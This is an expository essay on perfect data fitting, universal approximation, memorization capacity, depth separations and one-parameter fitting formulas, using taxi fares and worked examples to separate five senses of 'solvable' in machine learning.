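# Does fitting any dataset perfectly show that machine learning is solvable in principle?

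## The argument from perfect fit and the five questions it runs together

Machine learning is a way of getting rules out of examples. To make software that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a programmer collects photographs, labels each with the right answer, and runs a program that adjusts itself until its answers match hers. She doesn't write down what a cat looks like. A big enough program can match any finite list of examples perfectly, so long as no example appears twice with different answers. Some people take this to mean that machine learning can solve any problem in principle, and that all that remains is to build bigger computers. Some also hold that a program which gets every answer right has understood its subject.

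Suppose a visitor to a city keeps her taxi receipts to predict what the next ride will cost. She paid €5 for 1 kilometer, €7 for 2 and €9 for 3. Those three receipts are a *dataset*, a finite list of inputs (the distances), each paired with a label, the desired output (the fare). The city's taxi meters calculate fares from a tariff, say €3 to get in and €2 per kilometer. That tariff is the *target function*, the rule in the world that the data are examples of. The visitor has never seen the tariff and wants to learn it.

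A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. "Fare = a + b × distance" has two, a and b. *Training* means adjusting the parameters to reduce the error on the dataset. Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers; each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some parameters, adds others, and puts the results through a simple nonlinear function. To train one, a computer works out which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, changes them all slightly, and repeats. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, whose title uses a deliberately dry name for deep neural networks, accurately describes this as "a curve-fitting technique".

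With a = 3 and b = 2, the visitor's formula reproduces all three receipts. This is a *perfect fit*, meaning zero error on the training data, also called interpolation in the technical literature. *Generalization* is accuracy on inputs that were not in the training data, such as a 4-kilometer ride.

Many other formulas also fit the receipts perfectly. If x is the distance in kilometers, we can add any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the straight line. This product is zero at 1, 2 and 3 kilometers, so the new curve passes through the same three points. At 4 kilometers the product is 6. For a ride of that length, which costs €11, the model predicts a fare of €17 if we add the product once and −€1 if we subtract it twice.

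A perfect fit is also impossible if the data contain contradictory answers for the same input. Suppose the visitor takes another 2-kilometer ride late at night and pays €9. No formula that takes only the distance as input can fit both 2-kilometer receipts, however many parameters it has. A perfect fit becomes possible again once she adds the hour of the ride as a second input.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument has four steps.

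1. For any finite dataset in which no input carries two different labels, some large enough model fits it perfectly.
2. A learning problem is a dataset to be fitted.
3. So every learning problem is solvable in principle.
4. A model that gets every answer right has captured its subject.

The first step is undisputed mathematics. The third follows from the first two if "solvable" means only that some model fits the data. Few people would read the word so narrowly. The visitor already knows what her past rides cost, and she would call her problem solved when she could predict the cost of the next one. The fourth step is a separate claim and is also ambiguous, because "every answer" could mean every answer in the dataset or every answer to any possible question.

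At least five different questions hide inside "solvable".

1. **Can a model reproduce the data?** For the taxi receipts it can, in infinitely many ways.
2. **Can a model approximate the target function?** This asks whether some setting of the parameters gives nearly the right fare at every distance, including distances nobody has traveled yet. If the city caps all fares at €50, no straight line will do, and the visitor needs a richer family of curves.
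3. **Do the data pick the target function out?** Three receipts don't. If she settles on the straight line, it's because she prefers simple formulas. The general name for whatever makes a learner choose one perfect fit over the others is *inductive bias*.
4. **Can anyone find the function with feasible computing?** A combination lock with twenty digits has exactly one right answer. At a billion tries a second, going through all the combinations takes about 3,000 years.
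5. **Can anyone say which inputs produce an output, and how?** Suppose the model takes in the distance, the hour and the number of suitcases, and predicts €14. Someone may want to know which of these features made it €14 and not €11. Someone may also want to know the steps in between. Two programs can return the same fare for every ride while one of them multiplies and the other looks the ride up in a stored list.

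A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. For the taxi receipts, the answer is yes to the first two and no to the third. For the lock, the answer is yes to the third and, for practical purposes, no to the fourth. Researchers who study neural networks routinely separate several of these questions. Slides for a University of Washington course in winter 2026 list universal approximation by deep, narrow networks, which concerns the second question, as an established result. The same slides describe depth separation, the study of what deep networks can do that shallow ones can't, as "widely open" for optimization and generalization. Optimization, the search for good parameters, belongs under the fourth question, and generalization depends heavily on the third.

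### People who reason this way

Nobody seems to defend the four steps in exactly this form, but parts of them appear frequently, often in careful work.

*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of Michael Nielsen's online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, is one of the most accessible popular explanations of universal approximation. A model family has this property if, for any continuous function on a bounded region, some member of the family approximates it as closely as one likes. Nielsen then points out that many tasks can be treated as computing a function, such as naming a piece of music from a short sample, translating a Chinese text into English, or describing a film's plot and discussing its acting from the film file. He writes that neural networks can, in principle, do all these things and many more. A hasty reader could conclude from this that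 steps 1 to 3 are correct.

Nielsen gives several caveats. The network only approximates the function. For any tolerance ε greater than zero, some network's output g(x) stays within ε of the desired f(x) at every input, and a tighter tolerance generally takes more units. The function has to be continuous, without sudden jumps, although he thinks this seldom matters in practice. The existence of a network that translates Chinese doesn't mean that anyone has good techniques "for constructing or even recognizing such a network". He also remarks that his construction in effect builds a lookup table for the function. He values the theorem for settling whether a network can compute a given function at all, which leaves the question of what a good way to compute it would be.

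He adds in a footnote that translation is one of many functions, since a text usually has several acceptable translations. This matters for step 1 because if two translators render the same sentence differently and the dataset includes both versions, its labels contradict each other, and no function fits it exactly until somebody chooses between them.

A larger gap separates Nielsen's theorem from a learning problem. His chapter starts with a known, complicated function and the task of building a network that matches it. In learning, the function isn't given, and the visitor has only three receipts to work from. Nielsen knows this, and he calls the combination of universality with good learning algorithms "an attractive mix". But the theorem covers only universality, while the third and fourth questions both concern the learning algorithms.

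MindsDB, a company that makes machine-learning software, published a more practical version of the argument in *When to Assume Neural Networks Can Solve a Problem* (2020), which offers rules of thumb for customers who ask whether a problem is "doable". One example is a set of black-and-white pictures, 20 pixels by 20, of two unfamiliar objects that people could easily learn to tell apart. The post's author expects almost any network with millions of parameters to do as well as a human, given about a hundred examples. The author's reason is that a few million parameters could account for "every possible pattern" in 400 pixels of 255 values each.

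That can't be literally true, because the number of possible pictures is 255 multiplied by itself 400 times, which has 963 digits. A few million parameters are enough to fit a hundred labeled pictures, whatever the labels, and that answers the first question. The prediction that the network will sort *new* pictures correctly may well be true, but counting parameters doesn't establish it.

The rest of the MindsDB post is more guarded than this step. Its author has "almost certainty" only about problems that another machine-learning method has already solved. For problems that humans can't solve, the estimate drops to "reasonable probability", provided that the inputs are sufficient to infer the outputs, that they include any relevant context, and that the problem is of a size networks have handled before. In one example, a printing machine's yield depends on temperature and humidity. A network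 could learn the relation from records as well as an engineer could, but it couldn't infer from them that the yield falls to zero at 4,000 degrees because the machine melts. Another example is protein folding, where the task is to compute a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. The chain may well determine the shape, and the author reports encouraging results with 135 million parameters and half a day of training. But the author recognizes that a problem with a definite answer can still be out of reach, since learning to fold proteins might require learning a complete model of particle physics, for which "a few million parameters wouldn't be enough".

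### Lin's objection, and whether anyone had made the argument

The stakes were higher in a debate about forecasting. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as Bio Anchors, estimates when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that causes major social and economic change by performing a wide range of important tasks at or above human level. According to a summary by the research organization Epoch AI, the report treats computing power as the key bottleneck. It estimates how much computing is enough using several comparisons with biology, called "anchors". The anchors based on neural networks account for most of the result, according to Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Such a forecast needs some reason to believe that a network of the right size, trained with enough computing, would acquire the abilities that transformative AI requires.

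Jennifer Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, doubted that the reasons were good enough. Her review won a prize in a contest for criticism of work in effective altruism, and the judges' summary picks out two objections. There are reasons to doubt that the architectures of 2022 would scale up to general intelligence. And nobody knows how to specify a space of possible architectures that contains one that would, and that a computer could search efficiently. In the discussion that followed, Lin explained that part of her aim had been to push back against the claim that universal approximation for feedforward networks is positive evidence that deep learning will reach transformative AI. (A feedforward network passes its input through the layers once, and keeps no memory.)

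One commenter restated an example from the review, in which a large feedforward network trained only on additions with totals below 100 will never get 99 + 1 right, even though a network of that size has ample room for parameters that add properly. If that's correct, the answer to the second question is yes, but training still doesn't find those parameters. The commenter doubted that much followed from this. Lin had said that in practice feedforward networks search roughly the space of linear models, which are weighted sums of features, with all possible features allowed. The commenter objected that this class is enormously powerful if the features can be anything, so it's hard to see what it rules out, and that it wasn't clear why the point should extend to other architectures. Lin answered that a feedforward network performs a very limited kind of computation when it runs, one that excludes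 the use of memory. She agreed that she had given no crisp argument against other architectures and said she hadn't meant to claim one.

Another reader asked whether the argument Lin was attacking was in the report at all. The reader had quickly searched the text of all four parts and the appendices and found no mention of universal approximation as a reason to expect deep learning to scale. Lin replied that it was point 1 on page 19 of part 4, and that her main concern was with a different point there, 2b. On Lin's reading, then, the inference has a modest place in a serious forecast. It is a single numbered point in the part that Cotra devotes to timelines and responses to objections, and the forecast itself is based on estimates of computing power.

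The remaining disagreement was mostly about prior beliefs. A commenter on Lin's review roughly estimated how likely each side thought it was that the brain relies on a special architecture outside current algorithms, one that a search modeled on evolution would miss. To the commenter, Lin seemed to think this was about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous given the history of AI progress. Lin accepted this description and said she would like to see more work on estimating the probability. Universal approximation can't help with that estimate because it holds whether the right figure is 5% or 50%.

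### The strongest version

Refuting the four steps as they stand would be easy but not very interesting, because a defender could give up "any dataset" and "in principle" and still keep much of the argument.

The better argument starts from problems where the inputs contain everything needed to determine the answer, much as the MindsDB post requires. It assumes a large, varied dataset and a large network whose parameters are learned by the usual training methods, not set by hand. The defender says training will then fit the data well with a practical amount of computing, and the network will come close to the target function on new inputs of the same kind. This is an empirical claim, and engineers have produced a lot of evidence for it. Nielsen gave neural network translation as an example of what was possible in principle, and it is now an everyday service.

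The defender can also appeal to biology. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, describe evolution as a blind fitting process that adapts organisms to their environment, and ask whether the brain learns to perceive and act by a similar kind of brute-force fitting. They point to the power of artificial networks with millions of weights optimized over millions of observations. If blind fitting produced eyes and brains, calling something "only curve fitting" doesn't show that it must be inadequate.

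The defender can repair the claim about understanding in the same way. Reproducing the training data is a poor test of understanding, because a stored copy of the data would pass it. Teachers test whether students understand a subject by setting problems the students haven't seen before. The defender argues that a network that keeps getting new problems right has met the same standard, and that anyone who denies it has captured the subject should say what else they require.

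This version requires the answers to the second, third and fourth questions to be yes, and it assumes that success on new inputs settles what matters in the fifth. It would be wrong if some problems met every condition and training still failed on them, or if some networks predicted very well without containing the rule that generated their data.

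## A small network built by hand to reproduce any table

The first step of the argument, that some large enough model fits any dataset without contradictory labels, has a proof short enough to work through by hand. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), alongside experiments that trained image classifiers on random labels. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can exactly reproduce every label in any such dataset of n rows, where each row holds an input of d numbers and a label.

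The network consists of *ReLU units* (rectified linear units), a standard building block. A ReLU unit subtracts a threshold b from its input s and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, or in symbols max(0, s − b). Its graph is flat up to the threshold and then climbs with a slope of one. The first layer has n of these units. The second layer multiplies each unit's output by a weight, which may be negative, and adds up the products.

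### The construction

An input may have hundreds of dimensions, so the builder first reduces it to a single number. She picks a multiplier for each of the d coordinates, multiplies, and adds the results. Geometrically, this projects all the points onto a line. Two different points land on the same spot only if the line is at a right angle to the segment between them. A finite number of pairs can't rule out every direction, so almost any line picked at random keeps all the different points apart. If the same input appears in the table twice, the two copies coincide on every line, so the proof needs the condition about contradictory labels.

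Next she sorts the points along the line and puts one threshold just before each. The first point is then above one threshold, the second above two, and so on.

Only the weights remain to be chosen. Suppose the inputs are already single numbers, x = 1, 2 and 3, with labels 5, 1 and 4, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

- At x = 1 only the first unit gives anything but zero, and its output is 0.5. So 0.5w₁ = 5, and w₁ = 10.
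- At x = 2 the first two units output 1.5 and 0.5. So 15 + 0.5w₂ = 1, and w₂ = −28.
- At x = 3 the outputs are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. So 25 − 42 + 0.5w₃ = 4, and w₃ = 42.

The network has seven parameters (one multiplier, three thresholds and three weights), which is 2n + d for n = 3 and d = 1. The equations are triangular, meaning that each row adds exactly one new unknown. That unknown is multiplied by the distance from the row's point to its own threshold, which is never zero, so the equations always have a solution.

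The builder uses the labels only in the last step. If the labels were three other numbers instead of 5, 1 and 4, she would keep her line and thresholds and recalculate three weights. She doesn't need to know whether the labels follow any rule.

The network also needs few parameters. The hundred labeled pictures in MindsDB's example, with 400 pixels each, need 600 parameters, not a few million. A million pictures of 784 pixels need 2,000,784. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier construction by Livni and others needed on the order of d × n parameters, which would be hundreds of millions for the same million pictures. Zhang and colleagues also show how to make the network deeper and narrower by cutting the line into k intervals and giving each interval its own layer. Each layer is then about n/k units wide, and the total number of parameters still grows only in proportion to n + d.

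At x = 4, the three units output 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so the network predicts 35 − 70 + 63 = 28. But the choice of thresholds was fairly arbitrary. If the builder moves them to 0, 1 and 2, the weights become 5, −9 and 7. The fit is still perfect, but the prediction at x = 4 is now 7. (The proof requires thresholds strictly between the points, but a threshold exactly on the previous point also works because the unit outputs zero there.) With thresholds at 0, 1 and 2.9, the prediction is 70. A fourth unit with its threshold at 3 outputs zero on all three rows, so the builder can change its weight to make the prediction at x = 4 any number without affecting the fit.

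The construction also shows that finding *a* perfect fit can be trivial. The builder sorts a list and solves n easy equations, without any training.

### The universal approximation theorem

Reproducing a table requires an exact match at finitely many points. The second of the five questions is whether a model can approximate the target function, including at all the points in between. Nielsen's chapter illustrates the theorem that answers this question.

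Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for *sigmoidal* units. A function σ is sigmoidal if it tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Take any continuous sigmoidal σ, any continuous function f on the d-dimensional unit cube (all inputs whose d coordinates lie between 0 and 1), and any tolerance ε > 0. Then there is a finite sum

G(x) = α₁σ(y₁·x + θ₁) + … + α_Nσ(y_N·x + θ_N)

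with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube. Each term is one unit: y₁ holds the weights on its inputs, θ₁ shifts its threshold, and α₁ is the weight on its output. The whole sum is a network with a single hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output.

Two other proofs appeared the same year. Funahashi's *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (1989) allowed any closed and bounded region in place of the cube, with units that are continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989) did not require the units to be continuous, so a step from 0 to 1 also works. Hornik (1991) then showed that continuous units need only be bounded and not constant.

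The output of a ReLU unit grows without limit, so none of these conditions covers it directly. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, within a very broad class of unit functions that includes ReLU, the networks are universal if and only if the unit function isn't a polynomial. Polynomials fail because if every unit computes a polynomial of degree 3, any weighted sum of them has degree at most 3, however many units there are. They also showed that thresholds matter. Units that compute sin(wx) without a threshold are all antisymmetric about zero, so no sum of them comes near cos(x), which is symmetric.

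All these versions require a bounded region. Any one-input ReLU network with finitely many units is a straight line beyond its last threshold, so it can follow x² closely from 0 to 100 but not for all larger x. The function must also be continuous if the tolerance is to hold everywhere. If a parking fee jumps from €2 to €3 at sixty minutes, a network whose output changes continuously must pass through the values in between, so it will be wrong by about fifty cents or more near the jump. This restriction is mild, because Cybenko proved that a network can still get the answer right on all but an arbitrarily small share of the inputs.

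The more serious limit, which Nielsen pointed out, is that the theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists. Cybenko proves it by contradiction, assuming that these sums can't approximate some continuous functions and showing that the assumption can't hold. His proof doesn't provide the weights, and it puts no constraint on their size or on the number of units. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper "does not concern learning".

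Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network of this kind fails at a task, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. The visitor with two different fares for a 2-kilometer ride has the last of these problems. The theorem doesn't show which of the three is the cause in a given case, and Hornik and colleagues left open how many hidden units would be enough.

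### A table is not a function

The two theorems are easy to confuse because both have the form "some network exists that matches…". Zhang and colleagues distinguish their result, which is about a finite sample, from earlier results about functions over the entire domain. The size of the network in their construction depends only on the number of rows and coordinates. The size of a network that approximates a function over the entire domain depends on the function, and more irregular functions need more units.

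Like Nielsen's chapter, universal approximation also takes f as given, but a learner has only the table. The network that predicts 28 and the one that predicts 7 each closely approximate some continuous function that passes through the three points.

Sutherland (2025) points out in *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, that universality even makes one kind of guarantee harder to get. For any split of any finite set of points into two groups, a universal family contains a member that produces it. So if the learner may pick any member of the family, no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee good yes-or-no predictions on every possible problem. One remedy is to arrange the family into nested subfamilies of growing size and penalize the learner for moving to a larger one. This is an inductive bias that comes from the person who arranges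 the subfamilies, not from universality.

### What the theorem does rule out

The theorem still mattered because earlier networks had been limited in what they could represent. The *perceptron*, an early kind of network, has no hidden layer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Hornik and colleagues begin by recalling that, as Minsky and Papert showed in 1969, such a device can usefully represent only a narrow class of functions.

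The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or", for which the right answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights u and v and the threshold t. For the input (0, 0) the answer must be no, so t can't be negative. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it must be yes, so u > t and v > t. Adding these gives u + v > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t isn't negative, so u + v > t. But for (1, 1) the answer must be no, which requires u + v ≤ t. The perceptron therefore can't fit this table, even though it has only four rows and no contradictory labels, and neither more data nor better training will help.

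Two hidden ReLU units are enough to reproduce the XOR table. The formula max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0 when the inputs add up to 0, 1 when they add up to 1, and 0 when they add up to 2.

After 1969 it was reasonable to suspect that there were also functions that networks with a hidden layer couldn't represent. Hornik and colleagues ask in their introduction whether the successes of the 1980s reflected some deep capability or were "merely flukes". With enough hidden units, these networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, so a skeptic who believes that networks can't do some task has to give a reason other than representation. This is real progress for the overall argument, but it only removes one objection and doesn't give a reason to expect success.

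Hornik and colleagues went a bit further and concluded that the successes reflected the networks' universal approximation capabilities. This is harder to accept, because many other kinds of model have the same property and nobody had credited them with similar successes.

The oldest case is polynomials, which Weierstrass proved in 1885 can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as one likes. This doesn't conflict with the result of Leshno and colleagues, because polynomials can have any degree, whereas a one-hidden-layer network of degree-3 units can only produce polynomials of degree 3 or less. Polynomials can also fit tables. The parabola 5 − 4(x − 1) + 3.5(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through all three rows of the example with three parameters instead of seven, and predicts 14 at x = 4. A lookup table that returns the label of the nearest stored input also fits perfectly,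 but predicts 4 at x = 4. With enough entries, it can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

Sutherland remarks that "decision trees can do anything!!" is as true as the same slogan about neural networks, though people say it less often. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Some neural network approximates the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and so does some enormous decision tree. Lin objected to treating the theorem as evidence that neural networks in particular will reach human-level ability. It would be equally good evidence that decision trees will.

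### How many units it takes

If the theorem doesn't single out neural networks, perhaps the number of units required does. That number is easy to work out in one dimension. Suppose we approximate the taxi tariff of €2 per kilometer, for rides of up to 20 kilometers, using only units that output 0 below their threshold and 1 above it. Added together, such units make a staircase. To keep the errors within €1, each stair can be half a kilometer long, so the staircase needs 40 units. In general, for inputs between 0 and 1 and a function that never changes faster than M per unit of input, Sutherland proves that M/ε step units, rounded up to a whole number, are enough to keep the error within ε. Where the function is flat, as it would be beyond a fare cap, no stairs are needed.

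In d dimensions, the construction uses boxes instead of stairs. It divides the cube into boxes so small that the function changes by at most ε within each, and adds units that detect which box an input is in. There are M/ε boxes along each side, so about (M/ε)^d in all. If M/ε is 10, one input variable requires 10 boxes and ten require ten billion. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in a well-known dataset of handwritten digits, requires 10^784, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Even with this many boxes, the multidimensional construction keeps only the average error small, and other proofs are needed to keep the error small everywhere.

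Sutherland notes that no construction can avoid exponential growth if the network has to approximate *arbitrary* continuous functions. Nearly all of these functions are erratic and structureless, and no one has any use for them. The question is how much smaller the network can be for functions people care about.

Hoogland, in the essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, argues that any explanation of neural networks has to start here, because what makes them special is inseparable from what makes real-world target functions special. Andrew Barron proved one of the first results of this kind in 1993. He breaks the function down into waves, multiplies the size of each wave by its frequency, and adds up the results to get a number C, which measures how much the function oscillates. With N units in one hidden layer, the mean squared error is at most a constant times C²/N. Getting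 the typical error down to ε therefore takes on the order of C²/ε² units, and the number of dimensions no longer appears as an exponent. For C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that's around a hundred units, up to a constant.

Hoogland objects that Barron's bound still depends on the dimension through C, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is a fair warning about functions in general, but a function that varies along only one direction has the same C in 784 dimensions as in one. The bound therefore replaces a question about networks with an empirical question about whether the functions worth learning have a small C.

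For some functions, a network with more layers needs far fewer units, a possibility Funahashi had left for future study. The formula 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) uses two units to make a tent, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If a second copy takes the first one's output as its input, the result has two tents side by side, and every further copy doubles the number. Twenty copies, with 40 units in all, make a sawtooth with 1,048,576 straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer gets at most one bend from each unit, so it needs at least 1,048,575 units for the same sawtooth. Researchers call results of this type *depth separations*.

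Hoogland lists about a dozen such examples and finds most of them too specialized to reveal much about realistic targets. All of them are functions that one can compute step by step, with each step using the results of the last. For example, someone who has memorized how to add two numbers can add a long column without memorizing the totals of all possible columns. But a network that can express a function may still fail to learn it. Hoogland cites work on fractal-like functions that deep networks can express efficiently but training doesn't find in practice.

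A similar result from computer science needs fewer conditions. Networks of step units with one hidden layer can represent every yes-or-no function of d bits, but the width they need grows exponentially with d. Sutherland reports that if a computer can evaluate such a function in T steps, a network whose size grows only as T² can represent it. A million steps would then need roughly a trillion units, which is large but not absurd. This should be more useful to a defender of the argument than the universal approximation theorem, because it implies that a network of feasible size can do any task that has a fast program. The defender still has to show that the task has a fast program and that training will find the network.

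### How few parameters can hold a table

Newer constructions can fit a table with far fewer parameters than the 2n + d construction. Researchers study an architecture's *memorization capacity*, the largest number of points it can fit whatever their labels.

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that a network with two hidden layers needs only on the order of √n units to fit most datasets of n points. For a million points, that means layers of roughly a thousand units, compared with a million units in the hand-built network. The saving in parameters is much smaller, because every unit in one hidden layer connects to every unit in the next, which makes about a million connections. Their guarantee for deeper networks also requires a number of parameters proportional to n.

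Later constructions also needed fewer parameters. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) lists a drop from 2n + d to n^(2/3) and then to about √n. The last figure, from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir's *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), holds up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of input dimensions and points that aren't too close together. The networks that achieve these savings are deep. For evenly spaced inputs and a small number of possible labels, a 2025 construction fits n points if width times depth is about √n. Ignoring constant factors, a million points then fit into a network 100 units wide and 10 layers deep, with about 100,000 parameters, or one 10 units wide and 100 layers deep, with about 10,000.

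The deeper network has fewer parameters, but each one is a much longer number, so the network doesn't hold the same table in a tenth of the space. There are 2^n ways to label n points with yes or no. A network that can reproduce all of them needs at least 2^n different settings of its parameters, which must therefore hold at least n bits in total. With a million points and a thousand parameters, each parameter must hold at least a thousand bits on average, while ordinary software stores a parameter in 32 bits or fewer.

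## A formula with one parameter that fits any set of points

A network can use fewer parameters if each one has more digits, and this trade can continue until only one parameter is left. This complicates the old scientific habit of judging a good fit by how many adjustable numbers it took. The best-known expression of that habit is a joke about an elephant.

In 1953 Freeman Dyson, a physicist at Cornell, went to Chicago to show Enrico Fermi his team's calculations of how subatomic particles called mesons scatter off protons. The results agreed pretty well with Fermi's measurements. As Dyson (2004) tells it, Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations had used, and Dyson said four. Fermi then recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann used to say he could fit an elephant with four parameters, and with five could "make him wiggle his trunk". Fermi was right to be suspicious.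 The theory fitted the data but was wrong, because mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had thought of yet. Dyson later concluded that no theory without quarks could have been adequate.

Statistics also gives grounds for Fermi's suspicion. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2016) describes samples drawn from an exponential distribution, a curve with one free parameter. Two curves with two parameters each were also fitted to the samples. The Weibull fitted every sample better than the true curve did, and the normal fitted 98% of them better. The Weibull could hardly fit worse, because it includes the exponential as a special case, but the normal curve has the wrong shape altogether.

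James Wei tried to draw the elephant in 1975 and needed about 30 terms. Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, imagined a point traveling around the animal's outline and wrote the point's horizontal and vertical positions as sums of waves. They dropped the weakest waves and adjusted the rest until four complex numbers were enough. Each complex number has two parts, so Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, count eight parameters, or 20 including those set to zero. Their own elephant, seen from the front, has four nonzero wave coefficients, four zero ones, and a constant for the drawing's average radius, which they leave out of the count.

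### Three values in one number

Steven Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) fits an elephant, or any other set of points, with a single parameter. A simpler formula works the same way.

Suppose the data are 0.37 at x = 0, 0.82 at x = 1 and 0.05 at x = 2. Writing their decimal digits one after another gives θ = 0.378205. The formula makes a prediction at x by moving the decimal point in θ 2x places to the right and dropping the digits in front of it.

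- At x = 0 the point doesn't move, and the model outputs 0.378205, which is within 0.01 of 0.37.
- At x = 1, θ becomes 37.8205, and the output is 0.8205.
- At x = 2 it becomes 3782.05, and the output is 0.05.
- At x = 3 it becomes 378205, and nothing remains after the point.

The model predicts zero for the fourth point only because θ has no digits left. With θ = 0.37820599, it reproduces the same three values but predicts 0.99 for the fourth.

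Nobody would mistake this rule for a law of nature, partly because dropping the whole part makes the output jump. Piantadosi's formula is smooth. In the notation of Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, it is

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

where α is the parameter and τ is the number of binary digits, or bits, that store each value. The inputs x are whole numbers, and the values lie between 0 and 1.

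The formula comes from the *logistic map*, originally a model of population growth, which turns a population z into 4z(1 − z) at the next step. If z = sin²φ for some angle φ, then 4z(1 − z) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ), so each step doubles the angle. For example, 0.25 is sin² of 30°, and the next value, 0.75, is sin² of 60°. If the angle is written in binary as a fraction of a full turn, doubling it moves the binary point one place to the right, just as multiplying by ten moves a decimal point. The whole part can be dropped because the sine repeats after every full turn. After τ doublings, the bits of the next stored value come right after the binary point.

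The map is chaotic for the same reason, since digits too far out to matter at first eventually determine the output. A wrong digit in the decimal version spoils only the value it belongs to, but in the sine version it changes nearly all the later digits of the angle and therefore every later value. Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) reports that Piantadosi's parameters run to hundreds or thousands of digits and that one wrong digit soon produces a very different picture.

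Boué showed that the formula can reproduce sound and color images as well as drawings. One value of α produces a recording of a man saying "Hello world". Others produce small color pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks like those in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, so at 8 bits per number α needs 24,576 bits, or about 7,400 decimal digits. The smooth formula is less accurate than plain shifting. At 8 bits it guarantees an error below about 0.025, compared with 0.004 for the binary version of the hand-worked rule.

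He also fitted 95 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index, using about 230 decimal digits. The curve follows the index closely over those days. After that, its predictions are random values within the range of the earlier ones.

### What a plain sine curve can and can't fit

The simpler formula sin(x/T) can't fit every set of points, however close T is to zero, because it always equals 0 at x = 0 and so can't match a label of 1 there. A wave that oscillates fast enough passes close to every point between heights −1 and 1, but a fit must have the right height at the exact x of each data point. A commenter in an online discussion of Piantadosi's paper suggested that sin(x/T) would do just as well as the paper's formula, but later withdrew the suggestion.

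Adding a second parameter that shifts the wave sideways still doesn't let it fit every set of points. For the curve sin(ax + b), the heights at x = 0 and x = 2 always add up to 2cos(a) times the height at x = 1. If the heights at x = 0 and x = 1 are both 0, the height at x = 2 must also be 0. Another commenter pointed out that no such curve comes close to the labels 0, 0 and 1 at these points.

A plain sine curve does much better if each label is only yes or no and just the curve's sign has to match it. A family of models *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labeling them yes or no, some model in the family gets all the labels right. The *VC dimension* of the family, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Statisticians use it to bound the number of examples a learner needs.

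In familiar cases, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. A perceptron with d inputs has d weights and a threshold, and the Czech Technical University's *Statistical Machine Learning (WS2025/26) Seminar* (2025) proves that its VC dimension is d + 1. With two inputs, the VC dimension is three, so the perceptron can't shatter any set of four points. XOR is one of the labelings it can't produce. According to slides from the University of Toronto, the match with the parameter count is "just a coincidence".

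The sign of sin(ax) has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For example, the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 can have the labels no, yes and no. The Czech Technical University's solution sets a = 1011π, which makes ax equal to 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π at the three points. The sine is negative (no) when the number before the decimal point is odd and positive (yes) when it is even, so the answers are no, yes and no. Apart from the final 1, the digits of 1011 read from right to left give the labels, with 1 for no and 0 for yes. A fourth point at 0.0001 needs one more digit, and the pattern continues for any number of points.

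This works because the points are in convenient places. UC San Diego's *Surprising Properties of Two-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* claims too much when it says that the family can shatter any dataset. Consider the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the labels yes, yes, no and yes. Ignoring full turns, the first two labels put the angle a between 0° and 90°, and the third narrows it to between 60° and 90°. Then 4a lies between 240° and 360°, where the sine is negative, so the formula gives no for the fourth point instead of yes. Piantadosi's formula can fit these labels because it can produce any values at evenly spaced points.

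The same UC San Diego article describes a neural network whose parameter count understates its capacity even more. For d inputs, the network has two hidden layers, of d and 2d + 1 units, and it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region without adding units. Its units compute an unusual function that contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, one after another along the number line. To use a particular polynomial, a unit shifts its input to the stretch of the line where that polynomial appears. The size of the shift identifies the polynomial, so choosing among many polynomials requires numbers with many digits.

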